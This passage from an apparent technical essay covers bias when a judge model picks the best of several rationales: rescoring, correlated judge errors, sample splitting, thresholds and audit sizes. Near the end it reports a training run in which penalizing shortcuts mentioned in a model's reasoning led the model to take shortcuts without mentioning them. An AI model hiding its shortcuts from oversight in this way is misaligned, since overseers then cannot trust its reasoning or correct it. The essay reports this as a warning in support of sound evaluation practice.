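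In the essay example, the examiner would reread the prize essay, adding one reading to the first sixteen. The second mark would average 6.39, the essay's worth, while the first averages 7.97. A single new mark would still be off by about a point, but averaging four new marks would halve that error. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 selection questions, scoring on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and cut the typical error in a run's reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

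Two mistakes can let the bias back in. The first is averaging the examiner's old mark with the new one, which gives 7.18, still 0.79 too high. The second is trying the runner-up whenever the winner fails its second scoring. Suppose eight rationales each have a reliability of 0.6, fresh scores have an error of 0.1, and the bar is 0.7. Each rationale passes 16% of the time, but a pipeline that works down the list until one passes will accept something 75% of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) likewise argues that if a checker accepts some wrong answers, more attempts can't raise accuracy past a ceiling.

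A pipeline can save money by rescoring only some winners. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) argues that a check is useful only if its result could change the selection. By the same reasoning, if a gate sends winners that score below its threshold to a person, those winners don't need a second score.

### What each kind of second opinion can find

Scoring the chosen rationale again with the same selector corrects only the error that changes between runs. In an earlier example, soundness accounted for 50% of the variance in scores, persuasive style for 40% and scoring noise for 10%. The best of eight rationales then leads the average by 1.42 standard deviations, of which 0.71 is real and 0.71 is overstatement. Scoring it again would give a lead of 1.28, which removes only a fifth of the overstatement.

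The shares vary by task. Yagubyan attributed 44.7% of the variance in single scores to differences between runs on the same question, so rerunning would have helped more in that study.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, measured how much scores for the same text varied when one judge was rerun and when different judges were used. Over ten runs of one judge, the standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054, depending on what the judge was rating. Between three different judges, it was 0.100 to 0.221. Rerunning only one judge would therefore have missed most of the disagreement.

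*CyclicJudge* (2026) gives a formula for the error that remains when $K$ judges from a pool of $K_{\text{tot}}$ score everything:

$$\frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}.$$

Here $\sigma_\gamma^2$ is the variance of the judges' individual biases. This term doesn't depend on the number of repeated calls, so only adding judges reduces it. It reaches zero when every judge in the pool takes part, but it leaves out any bias that all the judges share, because the formula measures each bias relative to the pool's average.

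| Check on the winner | Cost | Scoring noise | Persuasive errors and liking for features | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same selector again | One more call | Removes its bias | Remain | Remains |
| Different model | One call to another model | Removes its bias | May remove part | May remove part |
| Independent label, from an expert or from running the code | Expert time or a working test | Reveals it | Reveals them | Reveals it |

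In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data, adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt, because errors were less correlated across model families (0.34) than within them (0.53). Even so, the 21 combinations together were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

Choosing a second model from a different family doesn't always help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* predicted that errors would be more strongly correlated within a family than across families, but found no consistent pattern. Choosing a more accurate second model may not help either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more of their errors. Cleverer weighting can't fix the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used judges from seven families and concluded that no way of weighting them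 could produce a third independent vote.

Another option is to add a different type of judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and "decision models", another kind of automated judge, grade work against written criteria. The two kinds still made correlated errors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when their instructions included a warning about its known weaknesses.

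Some errors can be detected without labels. If a model agrees that a function handles zero correctly and also agrees that it doesn't, at least one of those answers is wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses such contradictions, but notes that a shared error produces none if the models are consistent about it.

### Splitting labels that are too scarce to repeat

Expert labels are expensive, so developers are tempted to use the same labeled cases to pick a selector and to report how good it is. Suppose they compare ten equally good selectors on 200 cases, and each is right 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, the one that scores highest will appear, on average, about 5 points more accurate than it is.

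Sample splitting avoids this by using half of the cases to choose and the other half to report. Cross-fitting then swaps the halves and averages the two results, so every case is used for both choosing and reporting, but no choice is evaluated on the cases used to make it.

In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) examined 12 runs of programs that rewrite instructions for detecting toxic comments in six languages. Each run tried several versions of the instructions and returned one. To check whether the programs had discarded better versions, the researchers measured regret, which is how much more accurate the best available version was than the returned one in the worst language.

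1. The naive method found the best version on the test comments and subtracted the returned version's score on the same comments. The average regret was 2.1 points.
2. The cross-fitted method found the best version on one half of the comments and compared it with the returned version on the other half. After 200 random splits in both directions, the average regret was −0.1 points, with a 95% range from −1.1 to 1.1.

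The better versions had apparently never existed. Marchenko and Somov had predicted in advance that the cross-fitted regret would be at least 2 points.

Splitting removes luck with the test questions, but a gain might still disappear for other reasons. Four rewritten instructions gave statistically significant gains for the group that started out worst. When Marchenko and Somov ran the instructions on two other models, none of these gains held, and some became significant losses. A selector might likewise look good because it suits one reward model's tendencies, so developers should test it again when they change that model.

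Each half contains fewer cases, so the choice gets noisier. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, average over many splits so that the result depends less on any one of them. They estimate how well the whole selection procedure will do on new cases, rather than how good one particular winner is. That estimate is often more useful for a pipeline that will keep making choices. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) instead corrects the scores of leaderboard winners using simulated resampling of the test questions. The correction removed most of the bias in those scores, judging by results on questions held back from the ranking.

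### A bar that depends on the number of rationales

Suppose developers set a bar that 5% of unsound rationales pass. If a case produces only unsound rationales, with independent, normally distributed scores, the chance that the highest-scoring one passes rises quickly with the number of rationales, $n$. The last column shows how high the bar must be, in standard deviations above the average unsound rationale's score, to keep that chance at 5%.

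| Rationales | Chance that an unsound winner passes the old bar | Bar that keeps the chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.64 |
| 8 | 34% | 2.49 |
| 64 | 96% | 3.16 |

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) measured this effect in face recognition, where software compares a photograph with several reference photographs of a person. When the software used the highest similarity score, the threshold needed to keep false matches at 1% rose from 0.228 with one reference to 0.296 with four and 0.322 with nine. When it used the average score, the threshold fell to 0.133 with four references and 0.103 with nine. A pipeline that switches from selecting the best score to pooling scores therefore also needs a new threshold.

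Scores for real rationales are correlated, so the bars in the table are probably too strict. Developers can set a better bar by running the complete pipeline, with the $n$ it will use, on cases that experts have labeled. They then set the bar so that 5% of the unsound winners pass. They have to repeat this if they change $n$, the temperature, the prompt or the selector.

Raising the acceptance threshold can also make results worse. In the earlier example with slick analyses, good ones scored 0.8 and slick ones 0.9, so a threshold of 0.85 would reject every good analysis and accept only slick ones. Developers should therefore check that reliability rises with the winning score before raising the threshold.

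*Pause and Reflect* (2026) sets the threshold for pooled votes using conformal risk control, a statistical method that limits how often the system gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labeled ones. The limit applies to errors as a share of all cases, including abstentions, so under a 5% limit, a system that answered only 10% of cases could be wrong on half of its answers.

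### How many winners to label

An audit compares the average score of a sample of winning rationales with their average reliability, as labeled by experts. The sample must consist of winners because those are the rationales the pipeline uses. In the example with slick analyses, 200 random rationales would contain about two slick ones, but 200 winners from sets of eight would contain about 15.

If 70% of the labeled winners are reliable, the 95% margin of error for 200 labels is

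$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{200}} = 0.064,$$

or about 6 points. For 400 labels it is 4.5 points, and a margin of 2 points would take about 2,000. If the winning scores averaged 0.80, an audit of 200 would therefore show a real overstatement, but it couldn't distinguish 5 points from 15. At ten minutes per rationale, 200 labels take an expert about 33 hours.

Labeling one random rationale from each case as well would double the labeling but show whether selection helps. Suppose that in 40 of the 200 cases only the selected rationale is sound, and in 20 only the random one is. Selection then improves reliability by 10 percentage points, give or take 7.5.

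Using a language model as the labeler is cheaper but may hide the problem. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checked mathematical solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted, grouping the math problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution.

| Who checked the accepted solutions | Wrong, 2 attempts | Wrong, 3–4 attempts | Wrong, 5–8 attempts |
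|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 model, 32 billion parameters | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5 model, 72 billion parameters | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

Problems that need more attempts are also harder, so the rise across the table doesn't isolate the effect of sampling. But in every group, the language models found less than 55% as many wrong solutions as the human experts.

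### What a person should see

An engineer who reads only the winning rationale can't know whether the other seven agreed with it. In the earlier calculation with independent verdicts, a favorable winner could come from a set where the patch had a 94% chance of being good or from one where it had a 6% chance. The pipeline should also show how many rationales it wrote, how their verdicts were spread, and the strongest argument against the winner. This recommendation comes from the reasoning above, not from experiments with engineers.

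For the log-file patch, the summary might state that the model wrote eight analyses and scored the patch 3 out of 10 in three of them and 7 or more in the other five. It would be even more useful to show how many analyses make each claim. The claim that a request for zero lines returns the whole file appears in two analyses, while the claim about a problem with accented letters appears in only one. An engineer would then know which complaint to check first, though a claim that appears only once can still be right.

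The strongest dissent may score lower than other opposing rationales. Rationales 1 and 5 have the highest opposing score, 0.2, but neither mentions zero lines. Rationale 8 scored only 0.1, but its claim that zero lines works directly contradicts the winner. An engineer who saw the two claims together would know exactly what to run. The dissent's score may also be inflated, because the pipeline selected the dissent from several candidates.

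The pipeline should describe the spread of verdicts carefully, because Lail and Markham found that it predicts mistakes only weakly. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong judgment, the wrong one has the larger spread about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks when one model wrote all the analyses. When all eight verdicts agree, the pipeline could print how often experts confirmed the verdict in earlier unanimous cases, instead of "8 of 8 agree".

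### When the output goes back into training

Training the reward model on its own winning rationales will teach it to write more of what the selector scores highly, including persuasive errors. If training raised the share of slick analyses from 1% to 5%, the share of sets of eight with a slick winner would rise from 8% to 34%. The threshold and audit from before training would no longer apply.

Choosing training examples from more samples doesn't necessarily improve training. Rao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. Increasing the samples per problem from 2 to 16 tripled the number of pairs and took five times as much processing time, but average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 21.7% to 20.7%.

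Training against the text of a rationale also risks teaching the model to take shortcuts without mentioning them, which Google saw in a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalized shortcuts the model wrote about in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

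In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that training pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. A reward model's rationales are a different kind of text, but they could change similarly. If training penalizes rationales that express doubt, the model may learn to leave the doubt out without its verdicts becoming more reliable.

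Developers can reduce the risk by rewarding verdicts confirmed by outside evidence, such as a failed test, instead of text that the selector scores highly. They should also keep the audit labels and at least one selector out of training so they can use them to check the results.

### A procedure

1. Pool the verdicts if nobody needs to read a rationale. Tests with repeated judgments support this, although part of the measured gain came from broken ties.
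2. Let a single rationale override the pool only if software or a person can check its evidence. Tests on answers found small gains.
3. Before selecting, test how well the selector ranks rationales about the same answer. Tests on answers show that overall accuracy can mislead.
4. Score the winner again and report only the new score, preferably from a different model. The correction for scoring noise follows from a proof, and tests on rewritten instructions support it. The benefit of a different model for rationales is an argument from how judges' errors correlate.
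5. Set the bar with labeled winners at the $n$ in use. Face recognition provides measurements, but for rationales this rests on argument.
6. Have experts label 200 to 400 winners, and a random rationale from each of the same cases if the budget allows. The margins of error are standard statistics.
7. Show readers the number of rationales, the spread of verdicts, the counts for each claim and the strongest dissent. This rests on argument.
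8. If the output goes into training, repeat steps 5 and 6 after every round, with labels that training hasn't used. This rests on argument, and Google's training run is a related warning.
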